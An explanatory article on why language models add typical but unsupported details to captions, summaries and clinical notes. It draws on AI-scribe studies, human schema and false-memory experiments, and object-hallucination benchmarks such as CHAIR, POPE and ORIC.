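# Invented typical details in language models' descriptions of scenes and records

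## What is an invented typical detail?

An invented typical detail is a detail in a description that was absent from the material described but is usually present in material of that kind. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, sometimes add such details when they write picture captions, document summaries and notes of medical consultations. For example, a caption may mention a sink in a kitchen that has none, or a note may record a normal examination when the doctor did not examine the patient. Psychologists have studied the same error in human recall since the 1930s, and AI researchers call it a form of hallucination.

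Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case in *One note in three*. They ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, software that turns a consultation between doctor and patient into a draft clinical note. In one telephone consultation, the clinician says aloud that they would normally examine the patient but cannot. The draft note still has a physical-examination section, which describes the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues describe the fault as history rewritten as examination. An account given over the telephone appears in the section where a later reader expects to find what a clinician saw.

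A note of such a call can contain four kinds of statement. "The clinician was unable to examine the patient" repeats what is on the recording. "The clinician did not touch the rash" is nowhere on the recording, but it follows from the fact that the two spoke by telephone. Suppose that the note also ends with "advised to call back if the rash spreads", and that nobody gave this advice. Clinicians often do give it, so the sentence looks right, yet all that speaks for it is what usually happens in such calls. And "on examination, the rash was dry and red" contradicts the recording. (The line between what follows and what is merely usual is not always this easy to draw.)

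The examination in the real note contradicts the recording, but a consultation about a rash normally includes one. How common a detail is in cases of a kind is therefore separate from whether the source supports it. The source is the picture, recording, transcript, document or log that the model had to describe. A typical detail is one that most cases of a kind contain, such as a sink in a kitchen, whether or not the case being described does. It becomes an invented typical detail when a description states it as part of that case without support from the source. The source may not mention the detail, as with the advice to call back, or may show the opposite, as with the examination. If the source supports the detail, including it is not a mistake.

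Psychologists call this knowledge of what is usual a schema, meaning a person's organised general knowledge of what a kind of place, event or document usually contains. In an example from *Schema representations in distinct brain networks support narrative memory*, anyone who knows restaurants expects to sit down, order and eat, in that order. According to *Schematic memories develop quickly, but are not expressed unless necessary*, formal definitions require that a schema comes from many episodes and lacks the details of any single one. The second requirement matters here because general knowledge of restaurants gives good grounds for thinking that a couple at the next table ordered food, but contains nothing about what they ordered or whether they left before ordering. Schemas help people to understand and remember new information, as *To update or to create?* explains. The term "typical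 detail" leaves open whether a language model has something that deserves to be called a schema.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

"Hallucination" is the broader term, and researchers do not agree on what it covers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to computer vision, where it meant usefully filling in detail missing from a coarse or damaged image. Researchers on image captioning later used the word for objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. As language models began to answer questions from memory, without a source document, the word spread to false statements in general. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked at the papers on text with "hallucination" in the title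 at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of them define it as a confident or plausible error, which is the sense Kim and colleagues want to keep.

The older sense of "hallucination" is the useful one for descriptions. In this sense, a hallucination is content in a model's output that contradicts its source or is not supported by it. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, while factuality is agreement with the world, and an answer can have one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", it is factually correct but unfaithful, because the faithful answer is "Cape Town".

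Many papers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The division goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Four systems of the time wrote summaries, and the journalists' own opening sentences served as a fifth set. Three annotators read each summary against its article and marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. An intrinsic hallucination, in this study, misuses material from the article. One system, summarising a story about the London mayoral race, called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, when the article described him only as a likely rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the article, as when another system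 gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination, and extrinsic was far more common. The journalists' summaries did no better, at 77%, because the opening sentence of a news story often carries facts that the rest does not repeat. These systems are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. Researchers still use the two terms, but their meanings have changed. Most later work uses Ji and colleagues' wording, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source (the article dates the first approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019, the summary to 2021), while the source can neither support nor contradict extrinsic output. Bang and colleagues instead measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data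 and count anything that the input does not support as intrinsic. The invented advice to call back about a rash is therefore extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues and for Ji and colleagues, but intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' 2025 definition.

Neither label indicates whether a detail is typical. "Nigel" and the advice to call back are both additions from outside the source, so both count as extrinsic hallucinations, but only the advice is something one would expect to find there.

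### True by luck

An invented typical detail may well be true. The article about the mayoral race never gave the year of the election, but one system correctly added that it was 2016. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, and they were willing to accept such additions when they improve the summary. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong, so few would have been acceptable on those terms.

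Adding a correct year to a news summary does no harm, but a description reports what somebody or something observed. For example, a model given a photograph of half a kitchen might write that there is a sink by the window. If the sink is in the half outside the photograph, the sentence is true of the kitchen but false as a report of the picture. Similarly, a note might record normal heart sounds after a visit at which nobody listened to the heart. The entry is probably true, because most patients have normal heart sounds, but a colleague who reads it a month later will take it as a finding made that day and may see no need to listen again.

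In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that anyone who speaks of a hallucination should first name the reference (a document, a database, the world at large) and then sort each claim in the output as true, false or unknown against it. Only false claims are hallucinations. A claim that the reference cannot settle is unknown, which is not automatically an error. If a photograph shows only half of a kitchen and no sink is visible, "the kitchen has a sink" is unknown, but "the photograph shows a sink" is false. The same sentence in a caption can be read as either claim, and the scheme leaves the evaluator to decide which. For captions, clinical notes and summaries of logs, the second reading seems the right default, since people consult them to learn what the source contains. An invented typical detail is then an error even if it happens to be true.

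### How a vision-language model produces a description

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. The design that Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, document is a common one. Software first resizes the image and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a network with earlier training on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network then merges every block of two by two patches into one list and converts it into the form in which the language model represents words. An image of 448 by 448 pixels thus yields 1,024 patches and, after merging, 256 vision tokens. (A token is the unit that the model processes; in text it is a word or a piece of one.) The language model takes in the vision tokens together with the tokens of the prompt, and computes for every token in its vocabulary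 the probability that it comes next:

p(yᵢ | v, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here v stands for the vision tokens, x for the prompt, and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ for the part of the description the model has already written. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the description is complete. It can pick the most probable token or, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes, draw one at random according to the probabilities.

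Each new word thus depends on the image, the prompt and the words before it. After "a small kitchen with a stove, a fridge and a", no step in the procedure checks that the next noun corresponds to any patch of the image. The same holds when the source is a transcript or a log, whose tokens take the place of the vision tokens. Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo follow the same general plan, according to Shapourian and colleagues. Some newer "native" designs drop the separate encoder and process image and text within a single network. The strongest models are proprietary.

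### Are typical inventions harder to notice?

One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested entered a body temperature of 13.7 °C among a patient's vital signs. Anyone reading with a little attention will notice that, but a matter-of-fact description of a rash under the heading "examination" would not stand out, even if it were invented. A reader without the source can only compare a text with what such texts usually contain, and an invented typical detail matches that by definition. Kim and colleagues make a related point about confident errors in general, which give the reader no cue to check them.

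People can miss a wrong word that fits. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the original experiment by Erickson and Mattson, in which participants were warned that some questions might be distorted. They still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. The figure fell to 26.5% when the wrong name moved to the front of a sentence that they had to judge true or false. This is only an analogy for clinical notes. The participants had the right answer in memory, as does a clinician who signs a note minutes after the call. A colleague who was not on the call has no such memory, and closer attention to the note alone would not help.

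There is little direct evidence. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from several language models over three rounds. They report that the raters relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The study is small and largely interpretive, and both the tasks and the rating forms changed between rounds, so it cannot separate the effect of plausibility from that of difficulty or fatigue. Fox and colleagues expect the signing clinician to miss fluent errors, but say they inferred this from the form of the errors and did not measure it.

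The claim needs a test in which reviewers check the same notes with typical and bizarre errors planted in them. The errors should match in length, position and clinical importance, so that they differ only in plausibility. The result is uncertain because typical inventions are also predictable, and a reviewer who knows that scribes record examinations that never took place can check the examination section first.

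## What have memory experiments found, in people and in language models?

People who retell a story from memory tend to make it more ordinary. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers study a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it out from memory, some of them several times over months or years. In the versions he printed in *Remembering* (1932), canoes become boats, seal hunting becomes fishing, and the ghosts often disappear. Bartlett attributed these changes to schemas. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, a later commentary, notes that much of the data was far older than the theory, and that Bartlett considered schemas real, unconscious mental processes, not just constructs for organising results.

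Bartlett gave examples but no error rates, so *Remembering* does not show how often readers add typical details. The boat also replaces something in the tale, whereas an invented sink is usually added where the source had nothing. Later experimenters avoided both problems by leaving an expected item out of the material and counting how many people reported it anyway.

### An office without books

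Brewer and Treyens's *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places* (1981) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The experimenter asked each participant to wait for a moment in what looked like a graduate student's office. It had the expected desk and typewriter, but it also had a skull and no books. After 35 seconds the experimenter led the participant to another room and only then announced a memory test. Some participants wrote down every object they could recall, others drew the room, and a third group rated how sure they were that they had seen each object named on a list.

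The 30 people who wrote lists recalled, on average, 13.5 objects that had been in the office and 1.13 that had not, so about one object in thirteen was wrong. Nine people recalled books, though the office had none. Books made up roughly a quarter of the approximately 34 errors.

People were also good at recalling expected objects that really were in the office. This result is harder to interpret than the one for the books, because somebody who writes "desk" may remember the desk or may assume there was one, and Brewer and Treyens said they could not tell the two apart. One of their comparisons helps a little. Of the 10 people who were certain they had seen the typewriter, 9 had recalled it, but only 8 of the 16 who were certain they had seen the skull had recalled the skull. All of these people believed they had seen the object, so expectation seems to help people recall an object, and not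 only guess that it was there.

### Unstated actions in familiar stories

Stories about everyday routines produce the same error. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, studied scripts, their term for schemas for sequences of actions such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a doctor. To check that people share these scripts, they first had students list about 20 things that people generally do in one such situation. The lists overlapped heavily. Of the 730 actions mentioned for the restaurant, only four were each listed by just one person. For a visit to the doctor, "doctor examines" was among the most frequent entries.

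In one of the stories that Bower and colleagues then wrote, John feels bad and goes to the family doctor. He checks in with the receptionist, looks through some magazines and undresses when the nurse asks him to. The doctor is very nice to him and prescribes some pills, and John goes home. The story includes no examination. A reader who later recalls that the doctor examined John makes much the same mistake as the AI scribe that added a physical examination to its note of a telephone call, although an examination was possible in John's case and impossible over the telephone.

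Eighteen students read 18 such stories, each about eight lines long, and spent the next 20 minutes recalling an unrelated text. They then had one minute per story to reproduce it, word for word if they could. When a student had read only one story based on a script, such as a visit to the dentist, 19% of the actions they reported belonged to the script but not to the story. The share was 31% when they had read two stories based on the same script, and 28% when they had read three.

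The 19% is the better measure of the effect of general knowledge, because a student who has read about both a doctor and a dentist may also mix up the two stories. On average, the students recalled about three of the eight actions that a story stated, but added less than one of the dozen or so script actions that it left out.

A second experiment tested recognition. After half an hour, 45 students rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). When they had read one story per script, sentences from the stories averaged 5.46, unstated script actions 3.91, and false sentences that did not follow the script 1.71. The average for unstated script actions rose to 4.81 when the students had read three stories with the same script. Part of that rise again comes from mixing up stories, but ratings also rose, from 3.49 to 4.75, for actions that none of the stories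 had stated.

Bower and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, a reader fills in the whole script while reading and stores the completed version, marking whether each action was in the text. The marks fade, and the reader can no longer tell stated actions from unstated ones. This explains the basic error but not the influence of the other stories, because each story would have its own copy of the script. Bower and colleagues therefore preferred a second model, in which the reader stores only the sentences in the text, but reading them also activates the corresponding actions in the general script. At the test, the reader first searches memory for the sentence. If it is missing, the reader can mistake a strongly activated script action for something read and forgotten. A second story about a health professional activates the same script again, which makes the error more likely.

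### Unusual things, and a delay of two days

People often remember unusual things better than typical ones, which suggests that schemas do more than fill gaps in memory. Bower and colleagues found that people remembered events that interfered with the purpose of a routine better than the routine actions. Pezdek and colleagues (1989) furnished a graduate student's office and a preschool classroom with equal numbers of fitting and unfitting objects, and people recalled and recognised the unfitting ones better. One plausible reason is that things that do not belong attract attention. People are also less likely to confuse seeing them with inferring them, since nobody would infer that a room contained a skull just because it was an office.

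People can even feel that they recollect typical items that never occurred. Around 2000, Lampinen and colleagues asked participants who recognised an item whether they "remembered" encountering it, meaning that they could bring back the experience, or merely knew that it had been there. False "remember" judgments were more frequent when the test came 48 hours later, as one would expect if memory of an event fades faster than general knowledge of such events. A person's feeling of remembering a typical detail is therefore weak evidence that it occurred.

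### Word lists without their theme word

Much of the later work on false memory uses word lists, because they are easy to control. In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, participants study words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". These are all associated with "sleep", which is left off the list and called the critical lure. In the second experiment of *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995), participants falsely recalled the lure for 55% of the lists. On a later recognition test, they classified the lures as old rather than new about as often as they did the words they had studied.

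That rate is much higher than the 30% for books in the office, but the task is also less like describing a scene. "Sleep" is strongly associated with the other words, whereas books are typical of offices. Association and typicality often go together, and the DRM task cannot separate them. The task also strengthens the effect because all 15 words are associated with the same missing word, while a desk and a typewriter in an office are only loosely associated with books.

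### Does expectation usually help?

All of these experiments are somewhat artificial, because the experimenter removed something that people had good reason to expect. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, object that we can learn little from such material about how memory works in ordinary surroundings. Most offices do have books, so a person who fills a gap in memory with books will usually be right.

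To test this, they used unaltered photographs of kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and urban scenes. One group of people saw no pictures and listed what they would expect in each kind of place. A second group named what they could see in the pictures, to provide a record of what was there. Others looked at pictures for 2 or 10 seconds and later recalled the objects in them. The pattern of errors was the reverse of Brewer and Treyens's. The error rate was 9% for objects that people strongly expected in such a place and 18% for objects they did not expect.

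Expectation alone produced fairly accurate lists. Steyvers and Hemmer scored the first group's lists as if those people had been recalling a particular picture. The first object on a list was in the picture 85% of the time, and even after 16 guesses more than 55% of the objects were correct. The people who had seen the pictures did better, but by less than one might think, and their accuracy also fell as they listed more objects. They recalled both the most typical objects and the odd ones well, which partly reconciles the findings of Brewer and Treyens with those of Pezdek and colleagues.

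The objection is sound, but the two experiments measure different things. Suppose 95 of 100 offices contain books, and someone reports books in all 100 without looking. Only 5% of these reports are wrong. The false-report rate is the share of cases without an item in which the item is reported anyway. Here it is 100%, because the person reports books in all five offices that have none. Steyvers and Hemmer's 9% is low largely because typical things are usually there, whereas Brewer and Treyens measured how often people report typical things that are absent.

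In Steyvers and Hemmer's one clear case of the second kind, 19% of people recalled a tablecloth in a dining room that had none. They stress that this is below the 30% for books. The figure comes from a single object in a single picture, and it is about twice their overall error rate for expected objects. So the effect still occurs in unaltered scenes, but the occasions for it are rare.

For clinical notes, the false-report rate is the more relevant of the two, because a doctor most needs a colleague's note for the unusual parts of a consultation.

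Alba and Hasher had criticised schema theory more broadly in *Is Memory Schematic?* (1983). In their account of the theory, people select what fits the schema, keep the gist but not the wording, add their own interpretations, and merge the result into a single whole. After reviewing the experiments, they concluded that people store far more detail than the theory allows. The experiments above partly support this conclusion. Brewer and Treyens's participants listed about twelve real objects for every invented one, and Bower and colleagues' students clearly favoured the actions they had read. Schemas influence recall, but they add to a fairly detailed record rather than replace it.

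### The DRM task given to language models

The word lists are only a few lines of text, so researchers have also tested language models with them. Two papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. The first message contained all the lists (12 of them according to the main text, 18 according to the appendix). Then came 168 messages, each asking whether a particular word had been on any list, and the model answered with one letter for yes and another for no. The whole procedure ran with 30 variants of the prompt, because small changes in wording or punctuation can alter a model's answers. The three larger models correctly rejected between 98.9% and 100% of the critical lures, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that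 larger models are not susceptible to the human error.

The smaller models did worse, in different ways. Gemma 2 9B accepted 20.2% of the lures and none of the unrelated new words, which is a weaker form of the human pattern. Qwen2 7B accepted 31.7% of the lures but also 32.8% of the unrelated words, so it accepted words too readily in general, and its errors had nothing to do with the themes of the lists. If the test had not included unrelated words, Qwen2 7B's memory would have looked the most human of the models'.

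Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and followed Roediger and McDermott more closely. They told the model to act as a participant in a memory experiment and gave it 120 words from eight lists. The test had 48 words, half of them new. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, but it also accepted 11.4% of the critical lures, compared with 5.3% of other new words. Cao and colleagues call this highly consistent with the effect in humans. Two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure in the same test.

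A third test, from *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), used the easiest conditions. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B one list at a time and asked whether the lure was in it. The model never accepted a lure across 24 lists, each tested five times.

| Test | Model | Lists in the prompt | Critical lures accepted | Other new words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 12 or 18 | 20.2% | 0% |
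| | Gemma 2 27B | 12 or 18 | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 or 18 | 6.8% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 12 or 18 | 1.1% | 0% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 12 or 18 | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| | Qwen2 72B | 12 or 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 8 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Barman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0% | not reported |

The papers disagree largely about how to describe the result. De Langis and colleagues compare their models with people, who accept most of the lures, and conclude that the models are nearly immune. Cao and colleagues compare lures with other new words and conclude that the models show the human pattern. But an acceptance rate of 11.4% for lures is far below the human rate, and Cao and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference of six percentage points between lures and other new words. Given their numbers, "much weaker than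 in people, and perhaps present" would be a fairer description of the effect than "highly consistent".

Even so, GPT-4.1 made errors that the larger open models hardly made at all. Size does not explain this difference, because larger models did better in the first study, but in the second the strongest of the three models was the only one to accept any lures.

The instruction to act as a participant might have led GPT-4.1 to imitate human mistakes, but there is some evidence against this. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave nine models a series of memory tasks and found that telling a model to behave like a human participant usually made little difference, including on a word-recognition task. GPT-4.1 was not one of the nine. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were given the same instruction as GPT-4.1 and accepted nothing.

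The amount of similar material in the prompt may matter more. In another experiment by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 read 980 made-up pairings of objects and locations and then judged 1,960 pairings, half of them new combinations of familiar parts. Over the course of the test, its false acceptances of new combinations rose from 12.7% to 64.9%, though it still recognised nearly all the pairs it had read. An effect of the amount of material would fit with Qwen2.5-7B's clean record on single lists. But de Langis and colleagues saw no significant decline over their 168 questions, and their larger models coped with more lists than GPT-4.1 had.

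So it is unclear from these designs why GPT-4.1 differed. Finding out would require giving the same models both versions of the test and varying the number of lists and the instruction separately. The newest language models in these three studies date from early 2025, and current ones could well give different results.

### Similarity without a record

One kind of AI system does accept lures at close to the human rate. It uses an embedding model, which turns a word or passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) describes a DRM test in which such a system judges each word only by its similarity to the studied words, accepting it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set high enough to reject every unrelated word, the system accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). The paper compares this with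 the human figure of about 55%.

Barman and colleagues, who also wrote the earlier paper, explain the result with a short piece of geometry. Write f(x) for the score that the system gives a word x, and τ for the threshold. Suppose that every studied word clears the threshold by at least a margin m, so that f(x) ≥ τ + m. "Sleep" lies in the middle of "bed", "rest", "tired" and the others, which means that its numbers are nearly a weighted average of theirs. If it were exactly the average, its score would be the average of their scores, and it would clear the threshold by m as well. If it is off by a small distance δ, then

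f(lure) ≥ τ + m − δ

and the system still accepts the lure as long as δ is smaller than m. Raising the threshold to keep "sleep" out would eventually shut out some of the studied words too.

The match with the human rate deserves less weight than the geometry. A second embedding model, with a different threshold, accepted only 5 of the 24 lures. The 55% also comes from free recall, whereas the system performed a recognition test, on which people accept still more lures. And the first system rejected ten lures, so in those ten lists some studied word must have lacked the margin that the argument requires. (Barman and colleagues declare financial interests in a company, Dynamis Labs.)

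Barman and colleagues found, however, that Qwen2.5-7B rejected the lure every time, even though the lure is just as hard to tell from the studied words in the model's internal representations. They attribute this to the prompt, which contains the studied words. The model can check whether "sleep" is on the list, while people in a memory experiment have no copy to check.

### The source is still there

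The main weakness of the analogy between human recall and model descriptions is that the model can still read what it is describing. Brewer and Treyens's participants had left the office when the test began, but a language model that summarises a transcript has the transcript in its context, the text it can draw on while it writes. Cao and colleagues included a condition in which the model solved arithmetic problems between the study list and the test. Arithmetic prevents a person from rehearsing the list and lets the memory fade, but it only adds a few lines to the model's context, where the full list remains. GPT-4.1 still recognised every studied word in this condition.

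Wang and colleagues gave 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ten memory tasks, such as recalling digits, retelling a story and finding routes on a memorised map. The models had the material in their context and scored close to perfect on all ten tasks. Every model could repeat twenty digits, compared with about seven for people. Reminding the models that humans have limited memory did not reliably bring their scores closer to human ones.

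Taking the material away brought the models' scores much closer to those of people, above all on tasks of short-term memory such as digit span. In a set-up that Wang and colleagues call a compactor, the model first reads everything, may save no more than four short notes, and then answers the questions from the notes alone. But Wang and colleagues report that the compactor did not always forget the way people do. They also graded the retold stories by their overall similarity in meaning to the original, and a plausible added detail might hardly lower such a grade. It is therefore unclear whether a model that works from notes fills the gaps with typical details, as Bower and colleagues' students did. This matters in practice because some AI systems shorten long conversations or logs to a summary and continue from there.

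Human recall experiments show that general knowledge can supply details missing from a fading memory. These findings are less informative about a model that has a complete transcript in its context, because the transcript does not fade. If the model still invents a typical detail, it has failed to use information it had, and that needs a different explanation.

The nearest human comparison is a person who describes a picture while looking at it. Steyvers and Hemmer collected a few such descriptions of Brewer and Treyens's office, because their second group's pictures included a photograph of it. Three people listed a book. Steyvers and Hemmer note that some things in the photograph look like books, so these three may have misread what they saw, perhaps partly because they knew it was an office.

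## Do models report typical objects that a picture does not contain?

Models report objects that a picture does not contain, even when the picture is still available to them, and they do so more often when the object suits the scene. Several research groups have measured error rates from a few per cent to more than two thirds, depending on how they chose the pictures and whether they asked about an object or waited for the model to mention it. Most of the models they tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

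### CHAIR and POPE

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It relies on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds, such as persons, cars and sinks. A program goes through a model's caption, uses a list of synonyms to sort words like "woman" or "chef" under "person", and looks up whether the photograph contains an object of that kind. This gives two rates:

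CHAIRᵢ = (mentions of absent objects) / (all mentions of objects)

CHAIRₛ = (captions that mention an absent object) / (all captions)

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a kitchen with an oven and a refrigerator but no sink, and the caption is "A woman cooks in a kitchen with an oven, a refrigerator and a sink." The program finds four objects in the caption, one of them absent from the photograph, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/4. If a second caption, "A dog sleeps on a couch", is correct, then CHAIRᵢ for the two captions together is 1/6 and CHAIRₛ is 1/2. An invented curtain would not count, because curtains are not among the 80 kinds. CHAIR would count an invented giraffe the same as the sink, so it measures invented objects in general, whether or not they are typical of the scene.

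CHAIRₛ also tends to rise with caption length, since a model that names more objects has more chances to name an absent one. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied CHAIR to seven newer models. InternVL2.5-8B mentioned an absent object in 68.2% of its descriptions and MiniCPM-o 2.6 in only 22.9%, probably because InternVL2.5-8B wrote more. The shares of absent objects among all objects mentioned were much closer, at 18.7% and 13.7%.

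In 2023 Li, Du and colleagues replaced captions with yes-or-no questions. Their test, POPE, asks questions such as "Is there a sink in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about absent objects, called foils. Random foils can be any absent object, such as a surfboard when the picture shows a kitchen. Popular foils are absent objects that are common in the whole collection, such as a car. Co-occurring foils, which they call "adversarial", are the absent objects that most often appear in photographs with the objects in this one. If the kitchen has an oven and a refrigerator but no sink, a sink could well be one of these. If a model wrongly answers "yes" about the sink more often than about the surfboard, its answers are influenced to some extent by what is typical.

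POPE no longer separates models well. The same seven models all scored between 85.9% and 88.7% on it when Xu and colleagues compared them.

### Hiding an object that was there

The questions in POPE are about objects that were never in the photograph, while those in a newer test, POPEv2, are about objects that researchers have covered up. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs from the part of MS-COCO that developers commonly use for training, and made a copy of each with one object covered by a black patch. The object had to fill between 5% and 25% of the picture, so that it was neither trivial nor most of the scene. They then asked about the object in both versions, where the correct answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the copy.

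LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model from 2023, answered "yes" for 51% of the copies. (The "7B" means that the model has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable values in the network.) Newer models did better, though not always by much. LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a false-report rate of 33.8%, and InternVL2-26B had one of 34.8%. The small Qwen2-VL-2B had the lowest rate, 5.8%.

The pairs of pictures show whether a model simply tends to answer "no". Qwen2-VL-2B had a slight tendency to do so, since it missed 11.6% of the objects in the original photographs, but this is far too small to explain its low false-report rate.

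Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely on associations from their training data instead of on the picture. Their main result does not quite show this, because a model that processed the uncovered photograph in training might report the hidden dog because it retained something about that particular picture, rather than because dogs are typical of gardens. More specific evidence comes from one of their examples, a picture of a person, a bed and a remote control. While captioning it, the model gave higher scores to "TV" and "laptop", which were not in the picture, than to words for other absent objects that less often accompany a remote control.

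### The Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark

Yes-or-no questions do not show what a model will mention unprompted. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, therefore built a collection of pictures that lead models to describe something missing. They started from MS-COCO photographs and proceeded as follows:

1. A detector, GroundingDINO, searches the photograph for objects of the 80 kinds. The procedure keeps only those that it finds with reasonable confidence.
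2. The software masks one kind of object and runs the detector again, and repeats this until the detector no longer finds the object. A single pass can leave recognisable pieces.
3. A vision-language model writes ten detailed descriptions of the masked picture, with some randomness in the choice of words, so that the descriptions differ.
4. The picture stays in the collection for that model if at least five of the ten descriptions assert that the missing object is there.

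Yang and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 and several Qwen-VL models, and kept the about 800 pictures that had misled all of them. They then tested models on these pictures by asking "Is there any visible [object] in the image?" and by requesting a detailed description.

| Model | Answered "yes" when asked | Named the object in a description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5% | 67.9% |
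| Qwen2-VL-2B | 4.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6% | 47.0% |

These are not everyday rates. Yang and colleagues chose the pictures precisely because they mislead models, and a rate of around half or more in the last column is roughly what their fourth step guarantees. For comparison, they also ran CHAIR on Object HalBench, an existing test with ordinary photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned some absent object in 15.0% of its descriptions there, although CHAIR counts any of the 80 kinds and the masked pictures only one. The rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 52.7%. (Li, Zhou and colleagues report 46.7% for the same model on the same test, so even these figures depend on the details of the set-up.)

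The gap between the two columns is large for the Qwen models. When asked about the missing object, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "no" more than 96% of the time, but it included the object in nearly half of its descriptions. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in longer texts because each word depends on the ones already written. That may be so, but part of the gap arises because the researchers chose pictures that misled models in descriptions, without selecting for wrong answers to questions. A fair comparison would need pictures chosen without regard to either. Even so, a model can answer the questions correctly and still describe things that are not visible, so a good score on a test like POPE does not guarantee that its captions are reliable.

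Yang and colleagues sorted the pictures by hand into ten kinds of scene to see which objects mislead models in each. The missing object was most often a sink in bathrooms, a boat at waterfronts and a train on railways. This pattern is expected if models fill in typical objects, but it could also reflect which objects were available to mask. Researchers can mask only what a photograph contains, and photographs of railways usually contain trains, so trains would top the railway list even if a masked backpack misled the models just as often. Ruling this out would require knowing how many trains and backpacks the procedure masked, and what share of each made it into the final collection.

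The train was on the rails before the software hid it, so a model that is shown rails with a large blank shape on top and writes "a train" is right about the original scene but wrong about the picture. This is the same situation as the sink in the unseen half of a kitchen. The word "visible" in the direct question makes it clear that the question is about the picture, but POPEv2's question lacks that word. A careful person would probably write that something covers the middle of the picture, and might add that it could be a train.

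### Expected objects against unrelated ones

To show that typicality matters, a test has to compare typical absent objects with other absent objects. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) did this with unaltered photographs in *ORIC*. For each photograph, they found the most similar other photograph. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to score sentences such as "an image contains an oven" against the second photograph. Each sentence named an object absent from the first photograph, and they chose the best-scoring objects as the typical ones. In one example, GPT-4o correctly denied that there was a car on a baseball field but reported a sports ball that was not there.

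The first column of the comparison below gives the false-report rate for absent objects that the researchers drew at random, and the second gives the rate for absent objects that CLIP picked.

| Model | Random absent objects | Absent objects that suit the scene |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 28.4% |
| InternVL3-9B | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| Emu3 | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (a detector) | 14.5% | 47.0% |

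This is the clearest evidence from pictures that models report absent objects more often when those objects suit the scene than when they are unrelated to it. The rate was twice as high for GPT-4o and about eight times as high for InternVL3-9B. Labeling errors cannot explain much of this difference, because Li, Ling and colleagues checked 300 of their questions by hand and found errors in only 2%.

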